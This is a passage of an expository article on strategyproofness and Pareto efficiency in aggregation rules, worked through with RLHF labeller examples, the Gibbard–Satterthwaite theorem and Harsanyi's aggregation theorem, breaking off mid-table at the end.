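# Strategyproofness and Pareto efficiency in rules that aggregate rewards

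## What strategyproofness and Pareto efficiency require

An aggregation rule turns the stated preferences of several people into a single decision. Examples include elections, schemes that assign students to schools, and procedures that train a chatbot on thousands of human judgements. Social choice theory studies how such rules should combine people's preferences. Mechanism design, a neighbouring branch of economics, also considers that people may misstate their preferences when doing so gets them a better result.

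Both fields place two basic demands on a rule. The first, which economists call weak Pareto efficiency, or weak Pareto for short, is that the rule never picks an outcome if everyone involved would prefer another available one. The second, strategyproofness, is that nobody can gain by lying to the rule. Strategyproofness is reputed to be the stronger of the two, but testing this requires exact definitions, partly because "stronger" can mean at least three things.

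### How reward learning became an aggregation problem

Much recent work on these demands concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for adjusting language models to people's judgements. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores every output, so that the scores match people's choices as closely as possible. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with high scores.

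The fitting step assumes that one true reward function underlies the choices of all the labellers (the people who judge the outputs), and it treats their disagreement as noise. This is reasonable if the labellers are all trying to assess the same fact. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that it is not reasonable when people disagree because they hold different values. There is then no common truth to estimate, so the fitted reward is a compromise between the labellers. The fitting method determines how much each labeller counts, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

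*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) infers from voting theory that contributors who understand the rule can steer its result through how they label and which comparisons they supply. This predicts that they could benefit from doing so, but doesn't establish that paid labellers behave this way.

### Parties, reports and a first example

A party is a person or agent whose report enters the rule. Number the parties from 1 to $n$, and let $X$ be the set of feasible outcomes. Party $i$ values outcome $x$ at $u_i(x)$, its reward. A report is the reward function or ranking that a party submits, true or false, and a profile is one complete list of reports, $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$. The domain $D$ is the set of preferences that parties may hold and report. An aggregation rule is then a function

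$$f : D^n \to X,$$

which picks one outcome at every profile. Some rules return a lottery over outcomes instead.

The domain can decide whether a rule is open to manipulation. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof when labellers can misstate how often they choose one output over another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers the limiting case in which labellers can misstate which output they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. In that case, RLHF converges to a strategyproof rule.

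Much of the work on RLHF uses a domain of linear rewards. Every outcome $x$ has a list of features $\phi(x)$, every party $i$ has a list of weights $\theta_i$, and the reward is the weighted sum $u_i(x) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x)$. In a small example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a trained system must choose between two actions, and there are two labellers and two features. Labeller 1, with weights (1, 0), cares only about the first feature, and labeller 2, with weights (0, 1), only about the second. Action $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2), so labeller 1's reward for it is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2. The other rewards are calculated in the same way.

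| Action | Features | Reward to labeller 1 | Reward to labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $b$ | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 |

Real labellers compare outputs rather than writing down weights. The example assumes enough comparisons to recover the weights perfectly, so choosing how to label amounts to choosing which weights to report.

### Efficiency, unanimity and reach

A rule satisfies weak Pareto if, at every profile $u$,

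$$\text{there is no } x \in X \text{ with } u_i(x) > u_i(f(u)) \text{ for all } i.$$

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, call this the mildest efficiency requirement one can impose. Strong Pareto, which is what "Pareto efficient" means without a qualifier, also forbids an outcome when someone could gain at nobody's expense:

$$\text{there is no } x \in X \text{ with } u_i(x) \ge u_i(f(u)) \text{ for all } i \text{ and } u_j(x) > u_j(f(u)) \text{ for some } j.$$

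Both actions in the example are Pareto efficient, because moving from $a$ to $b$ lowers labeller 2's reward by 1/2 and moving from $b$ to $a$ lowers labeller 1's reward by 1/4. Weak Pareto therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, since it permits either choice, including the one that leaves labeller 2 with nothing.

Two more actions show what the conditions do exclude. Suppose action $c$, with features (1/4, 1/4), is also available and is worth 1/4 to each labeller. Both would rather have $a$, so a rule that picks $c$ violates weak Pareto. Now add action $d$, with features (1/2, 1/4), worth 1/2 to labeller 1 and 1/4 to labeller 2. Choosing $d$ satisfies weak Pareto because no other action is strictly better for both labellers, but it violates strong Pareto because $a$ gives labeller 2 more and labeller 1 the same.

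Unanimity is a much thinner demand. When all parties report the same preferences $v$, the rule must pick their shared favourite:

$$f(v, \dots, v) \in \arg\max_{x \in X} v(x).$$

Every rule that satisfies weak Pareto is unanimous, since when all reports are identical, everyone prefers the shared favourite to any lower-ranked action. The converse is false. A rule that picks the shared favourite when all reports are identical and action $c$ otherwise is unanimous, but it violates weak Pareto because it picks $c$ for the two labellers above.

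A rule is onto if no feasible outcome is permanently out of reach:

$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ there is a profile } u \in D^n \text{ with } f(u) = x.$$

A unanimous rule is also onto whenever each outcome is the sole favourite under some report in the domain. With linear rewards, an outcome may never be the sole favourite. The features of $d$ are the average of the features of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so whatever weights a labeller has, the reward for $d$ is the average of the other three rewards. It can tie for first place but never win outright. A unanimous rule on these four actions may therefore never pick $d$, in which case it is not onto.

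### What counts as a profitable lie

Write $u_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except party $i$. A rule is strategyproof if

$$u_i\big(f(u_i, u_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(v_i, u_{-i})\big)$$

for every party $i$, every true $u_i$ and false $v_i$ in the domain, and every list $u_{-i}$ of other reports. The true reward $u_i$ appears on both sides, because the party judges the result of its lie by what it really wants. The inequality must hold whatever the others report, including reports that are themselves lies, so a party never has to guess what anyone else will do. It is also a condition on one party at a time. Two parties who coordinate their reports may still gain under a strategyproof rule.

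Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the definition to noisy labels. A labeller chooses a weight vector, true or false, and the labels are drawn at random from it. Choosing the true vector must leave the labeller at least as well off on average as choosing a false one. They also define a weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, in which a labeller may gain by lying, but never by more than ε.

A party's regret at a profile is the most it could gain there by misreporting. A strategyproof rule has zero regret at every profile. If $a$ and $b$ are the only options, labeller 1's regret is at most 1/4, the difference between its rewards for them, and labeller 2's is at most 1/2. Under a rule that maximises the sum of reported rewards, labeller 1's regret is the full 1/4.

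Strategyproofness and both forms of Pareto efficiency can be defined without comparing one party's reward with another's. Doubling all of labeller 1's true rewards would change the size of its regret but not which outcomes are better or worse for it.

The conditions differ in how much of the rule we have to look at to test them. We can write the rule as a table with one row per profile. If two parties submit strict rankings of three outcomes, each has six possible reports, so the table has 36 rows. We can test weak Pareto on each row separately. To test strategyproofness, we take two rows that differ only in one party's report and check whether that party, with its preferences in the first row, would prefer the outcome in the second. Each row has ten such neighbours, five for each party, so there are 360 comparisons.

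This is also why an action $a$ can be Pareto efficient at a profile but cannot be strategyproof. An efficiency failure occurs in a single row and is easily fixed by replacing the outcome there with one that everyone prefers. But parties in neighbouring rows can then obtain the new outcome by misreporting, so they may benefit from a lie that previously gained them nothing.

### The outcome chosen and the ranking learned

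The word "Pareto" covers two different conditions in the RLHF literature. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, separates the underlying objects: a social choice function picks a single winner, while a social welfare function returns a complete ranking of the alternatives. Everything above concerned the winner. Ge and colleagues work with rankings, and their Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, the output ranking places $a$ above $b$. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) states the same idea as a condition on the learned reward function $r$:

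$$\text{if all parties rank } a \text{ above } b, \text{ then } r(a) > r(b).$$

This is the stronger of the two conditions. If a learned reward satisfies it, then no other candidate is preferred by everyone to the one with the highest reward, so choosing the top candidate satisfies weak Pareto. The reverse does not hold. Suppose all labellers rank three responses in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, and the learned rewards are 3, 1 and 2. A system that picks the response with the highest reward picks $a$, which everyone ranks first. But the reward function orders $b$ and $c$ incorrectly, so if $a$ is unavailable, the system will pick $c$, the response everyone likes least.

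From here on, "weak Pareto" and "Pareto efficient" refer to the outcome chosen, and the condition on rewards is called "Pareto for the learned ranking". Strategyproofness is one reason for this choice. Whether a lie benefits the liar depends on what the liar cares about, and most people care about what a system does, not about the scores inside it. Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly assume that labellers want to influence the final policy, meaning the trained system's behaviour, and care about the reward estimates only as a means to that.

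### Why designers want the truth

Barberà's *Notes on Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* (1996) starts from the point that whether a collective decision is good often depends on what the people affected want. A designer usually has to ask them, and the rule has only their answers to work with. Weak Pareto, too, applies to reported preferences. If the reports are false, a rule can satisfy it at every profile and still choose an outcome that all parties would give up for another. Conitzer and colleagues note that once people vote strategically, nobody can take their votes at face value.

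The revelation principle limits how far a designer can get round this by using a more elaborate procedure than asking people what they want, such as several rounds of questions or bids. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the first version of the principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973. The version that matters for strategyproofness has a short proof.

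Take any procedure $g$ that turns messages into an outcome, and suppose that each party has a message $s_i(u_i)$ that is best for it whatever the others send. Now build a new rule that asks for preferences and sends the best message on each party's behalf:

$$f(u) = g\big(s_1(u_1), \dots, s_n(u_n)\big).$$

If party $i$ could gain under the new rule by reporting $v_i$ instead of its true $u_i$, it could have gained in the old procedure by sending $s_i(v_i)$ instead of $s_i(u_i)$. But $s_i(u_i)$ was its best message. So the new rule is strategyproof, and it gives the same outcomes as the old procedure.

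Any impossibility result about strategyproof rules therefore also covers every procedure in which each party has a message that is best whatever the others do, so redesigning the questionnaire does not help. The principle in this form does not cover the many procedures that lack such a message. Later researchers, among them Roger Myerson, extended it to equilibria in which each party responds to what it expects from the others. The guarantee there is weaker, since honesty is a best response only if the other parties are honest too. The Academy also cautions that rules that ask parties directly for their information are tools of analysis and were never intended to describe real institutions.

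### Three readings of "stronger"

In logic, one property is stronger than another if it implies the other. On this reading, the claim is that every strategyproof rule satisfies weak Pareto, with no further conditions. This is easy to test, because one strategyproof rule that violates weak Pareto on even one profile would refute it.

On a more cautious reading, strategyproofness implies weak Pareto once the rule meets some additional requirement. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah gives the standard example in lecture notes: when parties report strict rankings, a rule that is both strategyproof and onto must be Pareto efficient. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, prove a related result for linear rewards. Their parties jointly choose a point on a curved surface such as a sphere, and each party wants the point that lies furthest in its own preferred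 direction. For strategyproof rules in that setting, being unanimous, being onto, satisfying weak Pareto and satisfying strong Pareto are all equivalent to dictatorship, in which the rule always picks a favourite outcome of one fixed party. Chen and Wang then show that if the parties may also choose points inside the sphere, strategyproof and unanimous rules without a dictator become possible. The cautious reading therefore needs to specify the feasible set as well as the domain.

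People may also mean that strategyproofness is harder to achieve. One way to measure this is to count rules. The table has 36 rows, with three outcomes to choose from in each, so there are 3³⁶ possible rules, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Multiplying the number of undominated outcomes in each row gives 191,102,976 rules that satisfy weak Pareto. Of all the possible rules, only 17 are strategyproof: three that ignore the reports, twelve that only ever choose between two of the three outcomes, and two dictatorships. By this measure, strategyproofness is far more demanding. But the count does not settle either of the other readings, since the rarity of strategyproof rules is no evidence that they are efficient. The count also depends heavily on the domain. Parties in this table may hold and report any ranking, and a narrower domain leaves fewer lies to guard against.

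## Constant and dictatorial rules

### A rule that ignores its reports

The easiest way to make a rule strategyproof is to ignore what people report. Suppose a rule always picks action $c$ from the earlier example. Neither labeller can gain by misreporting, since no report changes the outcome. But both prefer action $a$, so this constant rule violates weak Pareto. Strategyproofness alone therefore does not imply weak Pareto.

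When two parties submit strict rankings of three outcomes, a constant rule is Pareto inefficient in 14 of the 36 possible profiles, because both parties prefer the same other outcome to the one the rule picks.

In *CSC304 Lecture 15*, Shah presents constant rules and dictatorships as the two simple kinds of strategyproof rule and judges both unsatisfactory for most purposes. The constant rule shows how little strategyproofness guarantees to someone collecting preferences. Strategyproofness requires only that lying be no better for a labeller than telling the truth. Under a constant rule, the outcome is the same whatever labellers report, so those who answer at random do as well as those who answer carefully.

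Of the 17 strategyproof rules counted earlier, the 12 that choose between only two outcomes also violate weak Pareto, whenever both parties rank the excluded outcome first. That leaves the two dictatorships as the only strategyproof rules in the table that satisfy weak Pareto. The other 15 each have some outcome that they never choose. When parties may report any strict ranking, every inefficient strategyproof rule has such an outcome.

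### From onto to weak Pareto

The claim to prove is that a strategyproof, onto rule satisfies weak Pareto if parties may hold and report every strict ranking.

Start with unanimity. Let $v$ be any ranking and $x$ its favourite. Because the rule is onto, it picks $x$ at some profile $(r_1, \dots, r_n)$. Begin with everyone reporting $v$, and switch the parties to these other reports one at a time:

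$$(v, v, \dots, v) \to (r_1, v, \dots, v) \to \dots \to (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n).$$

Each party reports $v$ until its turn to switch. If $v$ is its true ranking, switching is a lie, so by strategyproofness it cannot lead to an outcome that $v$ ranks higher. Along the chain, the outcomes therefore never improve according to $v$. The last outcome is $x$, which $v$ ranks highest, so the first must also be $x$, and the rule is unanimous.

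This part of the proof also works on narrow domains. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) derives unanimity from the same two conditions when each party reports an interval and has single-peaked preferences, meaning that outcomes get worse for a party as they move away from its interval.

*Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power* (Bonifacio, 2023) gives a short proof of the remaining step. Suppose the rule picks $y$ at some profile although every party prefers $x$ to $y$. Let $w$ be a ranking with $x$ first, $y$ second and everything else below them in a fixed order. The proof replaces party 1's report with $w$ and keeps the other reports unchanged.

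The outcome is still $y$, because any other outcome would let a party gain by misreporting. If it became $x$, party 1 could have gained at the original profile by reporting $w$, since it prefers $x$ to $y$. If it became some third option $z$, a party whose true ranking was $w$ would prefer $y$ to $z$, and could get $y$ by submitting party 1's original report.

The same reasoning applies when party 2 switches to $w$, then party 3, and so on. At the end everyone reports $w$, and the outcome is still $y$. But $w$ has $x$ at the top, so unanimity requires $x$. The rule cannot have picked $y$ in the first place. With two parties and three outcomes, the steps look like this:

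| Profile | Party 1's report | Party 2's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $z, x, y$ | $x, z, y$ | $y$, by supposition |
| Party 1 switches | $x, y, z$ | $x, z, y$ | still $y$ |
| Party 2 switches | $x, y, z$ | $x, y, z$ | still $y$, but unanimity requires $x$ |

The proof needs a rich domain only to introduce $w$. For any $x$ and $y$ that the parties might face, somebody must be able to report $x$ first and $y$ second. Linear rewards can rule that out. If no labeller in the earlier example can have a negative weight, action $d$ is always worth at least as much as $c$, so nobody can rank $a$ first and $c$ alone in second place. The proof then fails at this step, but that doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

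The argument uses the assumption that the rule is onto only to ensure that the rule picks $x$ at some profile. So on the full domain of strict rankings, any strategyproof rule is efficient among the outcomes it can pick. A designer who wants efficiency from such a rule should check which outcomes it can never pick, such as options removed before anyone reported a ranking.

Together with the implications noted earlier, this means that ontoness, unanimity and weak Pareto efficiency are equivalent for strategyproof rules on this domain. Weak and strong Pareto efficiency are also equivalent, because a party with a strict ranking is never indifferent between two different outcomes.

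### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Very few rules meet the conditions of that proof when there are three or more outcomes. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if parties may report any strict ranking of at least three outcomes, every strategyproof and onto rule is a dictatorship. Gibbard (1973) derived this result in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* from a more general theorem about procedures in which people can send any kind of message. Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975.

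Strategyproofness can be restated as a condition on how outcomes respond to changes in the reports. Suppose a rule picks $x$, and the parties then change their reports so that each party still ranks below $x$ every outcome it ranked below $x$ before. The rule is monotonic if it still picks $x$ after every such change. Muller and Satterthwaite (1977), in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, showed that when all strict rankings are possible, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is monotonic.

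Reny (2001), in *Arrow’s theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, proves one direction by changing one report at a time. Suppose party $i$ changes its ranking but keeps everything that was below $x$ below it, and the outcome moves from $x$ to $z$. Strategyproofness implies that the old ranking had $x$ above $z$, since otherwise party $i$ would have gained by misreporting. The new ranking therefore also has $x$ above $z$. But then a party whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one, which contradicts strategyproofness.

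For the other direction, suppose a party prefers $x$ to $y$ and can change the outcome from $y$ to $x$ by lying. Now suppose it submits a report with $x$ first and $y$ second. Compared with the lie, no alternative has moved above $x$, so a monotonic rule must pick $x$. Compared with the truth, no alternative has moved above $y$, because $x$ was already above it, so the rule must also pick $y$. It can't pick both, so no such lie exists. The proof of weak Pareto used the same report, and this proof needs the same richness of the domain. Klaus and Bochet, in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, give separate conditions on the domain for the two directions.

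In his lecture, Shah proves the theorem for two parties in a few steps, using weak Pareto and monotonicity. Let party 1 rank $x$ first and $y$ second, and let party 2 rank $y$ first and $x$ second. Weak Pareto allows only $x$ or $y$. Suppose the rule picks $x$.

Now let party 2 move $x$ from second place to last. Both parties still prefer $y$ to everything except possibly $x$, so the rule must again pick $x$ or $y$. It can't pick $y$, because party 2 could then have obtained its favourite at the first profile by pretending to rank $x$ last. So the rule picks $x$ even when party 2 likes it least. By monotonicity, it picks $x$ whenever party 1 ranks $x$ first, whatever party 2 reports.

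If there is a third outcome $z$, party 1's control extends to every outcome. Suppose party 1 ranks $y$ first and party 2 ranks $z$ first. By the same argument as before, either party 1 gets $y$ whenever it ranks $y$ first, or party 2 gets $z$ whenever it ranks $z$ first. Party 2 cannot have that power over $z$, because the rule would then have to pick both $x$ and $z$ when party 1 ranks $x$ first and party 2 ranks $z$ first. So party 1 controls $y$ as well, and by the same reasoning it controls every other outcome. If the rule had picked $y$ at the start, party 2 would have been the dictator.

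*Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through the same case as a colouring puzzle. Two committee members are choosing red, blue or yellow paint for a bike shed, and the solver must assign a colour to each of their 36 possible profiles. Profiles with a shared favourite get that colour. In one of the other profiles, both members rank red last but disagree about blue and yellow. Choosing either blue or yellow there determines the colour of every remaining profile, and the member whose favourite is chosen becomes the dictator.

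Asking parties for numerical rewards instead of rankings does not make more rules strategyproof. Suppose a party could submit two reward functions that rank the outcomes in the same strict order but lead to different outcomes. If the party's true rewards were the ones that led to the worse outcome, it would gain by submitting the others. A strategyproof rule must therefore use only the order of each party's preferences and ignore their strength.

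Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to derive a bound on RLHF. They embed voting problems in RLHF problems with the same preference orders, so that a good strategyproof algorithm would yield a voting rule that is impossible under the theorem. They find that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof algorithm has a worst-case expected loss of at least $(k-1)/k$, compared with the policy that is best for the labellers on average.

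A loss of this size can arise in a dictatorship with ten labellers. Nine of them value one action at 1 and another at 0, and the dictator values the first at 0.99 and the second at 1. The dictatorship picks the second action, which gives an average reward of 0.1, while the first would give 0.999. This choice is still Pareto efficient, because switching to the first action would lower the dictator's reward by 0.01.

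Strategyproofness can force dictatorship even when the efficiency requirement excludes no rules. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, consider only profiles where no outcome is better than another for everyone, so every rule satisfies weak Pareto. With at least three parties, a strategyproof rule that can pick three or more outcomes on these profiles is still a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed party always gets its favourite among the outcomes the rule can pick.

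Their paper also shows that enlarging a domain can make room for a good rule, so a domain's shape matters as well as its size. Take an odd number of parties and three outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$, and add the profiles in which everyone ranks $z$ first. Let the rule pick $z$ at the added profiles and hold a majority vote between $x$ and $y$ at all the others. This rule can pick all three outcomes, is Pareto efficient, and has no dictator. It is also strategyproof because, if $x$ wins, at least one party ranks $x$ above $z$, so a party that prefers $z$ cannot create unanimous support for $z$ by changing its own report.

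Excluding some rankings does not always prevent dictatorship either. In *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025) identify a class of restricted domains on which every unanimous and strategyproof rule is still dictatorial.

### Majority vote between two options

The proof of the theorem needs a third outcome to extend control over one outcome to control over all of them. With only two outcomes, we can use majority vote. Suppose three labellers vote between $a$ and $b$. Voting for $b$ never helps a labeller who prefers $a$, so nobody gains by lying. If all three prefer $a$, then $a$ wins, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto. Any two labellers can outvote the third, so there is no dictator.

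Not every rule for choosing between two options is strategyproof. The LessWrong post describes a committee that paints its shed red exactly when an odd number of members put red first. If only one of three members prefers red, the outcome is red, but a member who prefers blue can claim to prefer red, which raises the count to two and makes the outcome blue. If all three prefer red, the count is three and red wins, and if all three prefer blue, the count is zero and blue wins. The rule therefore satisfies weak Pareto without being strategyproof. Since a constant rule is strategyproof but violates weak Pareto, neither condition implies the other, even with two options.

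Reducing a larger choice to a series of two-way votes can give labellers a reason to misreport their rankings. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as follows.

| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
| 2 | $y$ | $z$ | $x$ |
| 3 | $z$ | $x$ | $y$ |

The rule holds a vote between $x$ and $y$, then a vote between the winner and $z$. If all the labellers report honestly, $x$ beats $y$ by two votes to one and then loses to $z$ by the same margin. If labeller 1 instead reports the order $y, x, z$, then $y$ wins the first vote and beats $z$ in the second. By lying, labeller 1 gets its second choice instead of its third, although lying could not have helped it if either vote had been the whole decision.

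### A dictator with more than one favourite

A dictatorship can violate strong Pareto when rankings are not strict. Suppose the available actions are $a$, $c$ and $d$ from the earlier example, and labeller 1 is the dictator. Labeller 1 is indifferent between its favourites, $a$ and $d$, so a dictatorship may pick either. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of $d$, it violates strong Pareto because labeller 2 prefers $a$.

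The rule satisfies weak Pareto because no outcome is strictly better for the dictator, labeller 1, than the one chosen, so none can be strictly better for everyone. It is also strategyproof if it breaks ties in a fixed order, since labeller 1 always gets a favourite outcome and labeller 2 has no influence.

If labeller 2 chooses among the dictator's favourites, it picks $a$, and the outcome is Pareto efficient. Neither labeller has a reason to lie, because labeller 1 still gets a favourite and labeller 2 cannot change the set it chooses from. Economists call this rule a serial dictatorship. It extends to any number of parties, with each choosing among the outcomes that all the earlier parties have left tied.

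Other ways of settling ties can make a dictatorship manipulable. Suppose the dictator is indifferent among four outcomes and leaves the decision to a Borda count among three other parties, each of which gives 3 points to its favourite, 2 to the next, then 1 and 0. In Shah's example, two parties rank the outcomes $x, w, y, z$ and the third ranks them $w, x, y, z$. With honest reports, $x$ beats $w$ by 8 points to 7. If the third party moves $x$ to last place, $x$ drops to 6 points and $w$ wins. The rule is still a dictatorship, because the dictator gets a favourite outcome, but it is not strategyproof.

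### Linear rewards on a curved boundary

Linear rewards exclude many rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. Its conclusion still holds in at least one setting, where a group chooses a point on a sphere. Chatterjee, Peters and Storcken asked in 2015 whether strategyproofness and Pareto efficiency together force dictatorship in this setting. Chen and Wang proved in September 2026 that they do, and that unanimity is enough in place of Pareto efficiency.

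In their set-up, an outcome is a list $y$ of $d \ge 2$ features that lies on the boundary of a strictly convex body $K$, which is a solid, such as a ball, whose surface contains no straight segments. Each party has linear rewards, and its list of weights $p_i$ has length 1 and can point in any direction, so weights can be negative. Because the surface has no straight segments, each party has exactly one favourite point, which rules out the ties that were a problem for the dictator above.

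On a circle of radius 1, let party 1's favourite point be at 0° and party 2's at 90°. A natural compromise is the point halfway between the reports, at 45°, which gives each party a reward of about 0.71. But if party 1 reports −60° instead, the halfway point moves to 15° and party 1's reward rises to about 0.97. By Chen and Wang's theorem, every unanimous rule on the circle, unless it is a dictatorship, sometimes lets a party gain by misreporting its favourite.

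The proof rests on what they call the attainable menu. Fix party 2's report and list every outcome that party 1 could obtain by varying its own:

$$M_1(p_2) = \{ f(r_1, p_2) : r_1 \text{ is a possible report} \}.$$

If the rule is strategyproof, party 1 gets the best item on this menu by telling the truth. The menu is the whole boundary when party 1 is the dictator, and contains only party 2's favourite when party 2 is the dictator. The aim is to show that no menu between these two is possible.

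Suppose party 1's menu were an arc of the circle. Party 1 alone would have no reason to lie if the rule always gave it the best point on the arc. The trouble comes from party 2, whose report determines which arc party 1 gets. By combining both parties' incentives, Chen and Wang show that if we fill in the menu to make a convex shape $C$, there must be another convex shape $D$ such that

$$K = C + D,$$

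where the sum contains every point obtained by adding a point of $C$ to a point of $D$. This is the hard part of the paper, and takes up most of its appendices.

Filling in an arc creates a straight edge between its endpoints, and adding another shape cannot remove that edge. A disc has no straight edges, so the menu cannot be an arc. A smaller disc would pass this test, since two smaller discs can add up to a larger one, but some items on the menu would lie inside $K$, where the rule may not choose. The only menus left are the entire boundary and a single point, which must be party 2's favourite by unanimity.

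It remains to show that party 2 cannot switch between these two menus by changing its report. Suppose that reporting $q$ gives party 1 a free choice, while reporting $r$ produces party 2's favourite under $r$. Let $q$ be party 2's true direction, and let party 1 want the opposite. If party 2 reports honestly, it gets its worst point on the circle. Strategyproofness requires that reporting $r$ be no better, so $r$ must be opposite to $q$. This holds for every such pair of reports, so there can be only one $q$ and one $r$. Since party 2 has infinitely many possible reports, the same kind of menu must apply to all of them, and the same party always decides. Chen and Wang extend the result to more parties by merging two parties into one and showing that control cannot pass between them.

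This implies the equivalence stated earlier between dictatorship and being onto, unanimous or Pareto efficient. The theorem does not apply to rules that meet none of these conditions, such as constant rules, which are again strategyproof.

It also requires at least two dimensions. In one dimension, the boundary of an interval is its two endpoints, so the parties choose between two options. A rule that picks the upper endpoint whenever either of two parties wants it is strategyproof and unanimous, and has no dictator.

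The theorem assumes that weights can point in any direction, but in reward learning the features may all be things that people want more of. On the circle, parties with no negative weights have their favourites along a quarter of the circumference, and with three such parties, picking the middle favourite is strategyproof and unanimous. The theorem also does not directly cover a system that must choose from a finite list of responses, because such a list is not a strictly convex boundary. Once parties may choose points inside $K$, rules without a dictator become possible, including a fixed weighted average of the parties' favourites.

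## Maximising the sum of reported rewards

A dictatorship gives all the weight to one party. The obvious alternative is to give every party some weight and pick the outcome with the highest total:

$$f(u) \in \arg\max_{x \in X} \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, u_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0,$$

where the designer fixes the weights $w_i$ in advance. This rule is Pareto efficient at every profile. Suppose some other outcome were at least as good for all parties and strictly better for one. No term of the sum would be smaller there and one would be larger, so that outcome would have a higher total and the rule would have picked it. If some of the weights are zero, the rule still satisfies weak Pareto, but it can violate strong Pareto through badly broken ties, as a dictatorship can.

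An outcome can be Pareto efficient without maximising any weighted sum of rewards. Suppose three outcomes give two parties rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is Pareto efficient because switching to either of the others makes one party worse off. But if the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is 0.4, while one of the other two always reaches at least 0.5. If lotteries are allowed, the third outcome is no longer efficient, because a coin toss between the first two gives each party 0.5 on average. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that when an agent may randomise between policies, its Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of expected rewards, apart from ties when a weight is zero.

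### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The argument above shows that sums are efficient, but not why a group should use one. Harsanyi (1955) gave a reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. If each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group does too, and a Pareto condition connects the group's ranking to the individual rankings, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

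*Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, by Pivato, sets out how the signs of the weights depend on the Pareto condition. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, some weights may be negative. If it must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative. Strong Pareto, applied to lotteries, makes every weight positive.

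Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses little mathematics. Ann and Bob can each get either a fruit they like or a coconut, which they like least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or both get coconuts. In the other, it decides which of them gets the fruit while the other gets a coconut. Ann's chance of getting her fruit is one half either way, and so is Bob's, so by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good. Write $V$ for the group's utility and set it to 0 when both get coconuts. Then

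$$\tfrac12 V(\text{both}) = \tfrac12 V(\text{Ann only}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{Bob only}),$$

so the value of both getting their fruit is the sum of the two separate values. Similar steps show that each separate value is proportional to that person's own utility. This proof needs outcomes for Ann and Bob that can be combined freely.

The result still holds approximately when the Pareto conditions are slightly violated. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if a group's utility violates these conditions by no more than a given amount, it lies within half that amount of a weighted sum.

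The Pareto efficiency of maximising the sum depends on people having the same beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises the equally weighted sum will split it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Each then gets 20, so before the robot looks, both would prefer that it allocate the cake by colour.

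*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that alignment researchers often cite Harsanyi to justify adding up preferences. The paper objects that labellers often judge things like whether an output is harmful, and a sum of such judgements need not measure anyone's welfare.

The theorem also doesn't cover lying, because it takes one list of true preferences as given. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018) describes it as a result about a "single profile" of utilities. Nor does the theorem fix the weights. Expected utility leaves the scale of each person's utility open, so somebody has to decide how much a unit of Ann's counts against a unit of Bob's. When the rule adds up reports without rescaling them, the parties can influence that decision.

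### The lie in the two-labeller example

The two labellers from the earlier example have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their rewards count equally in the sum. Suppose labeller 1 instead reports (1, −1), as if it disliked the second feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this lie to show that maximising reported welfare is not strategyproof.

| Action | Labeller 1, true | Labeller 1, reported | Labeller 2 | Total if both are honest | Total after the lie |
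|---|---|---|---|---|---|
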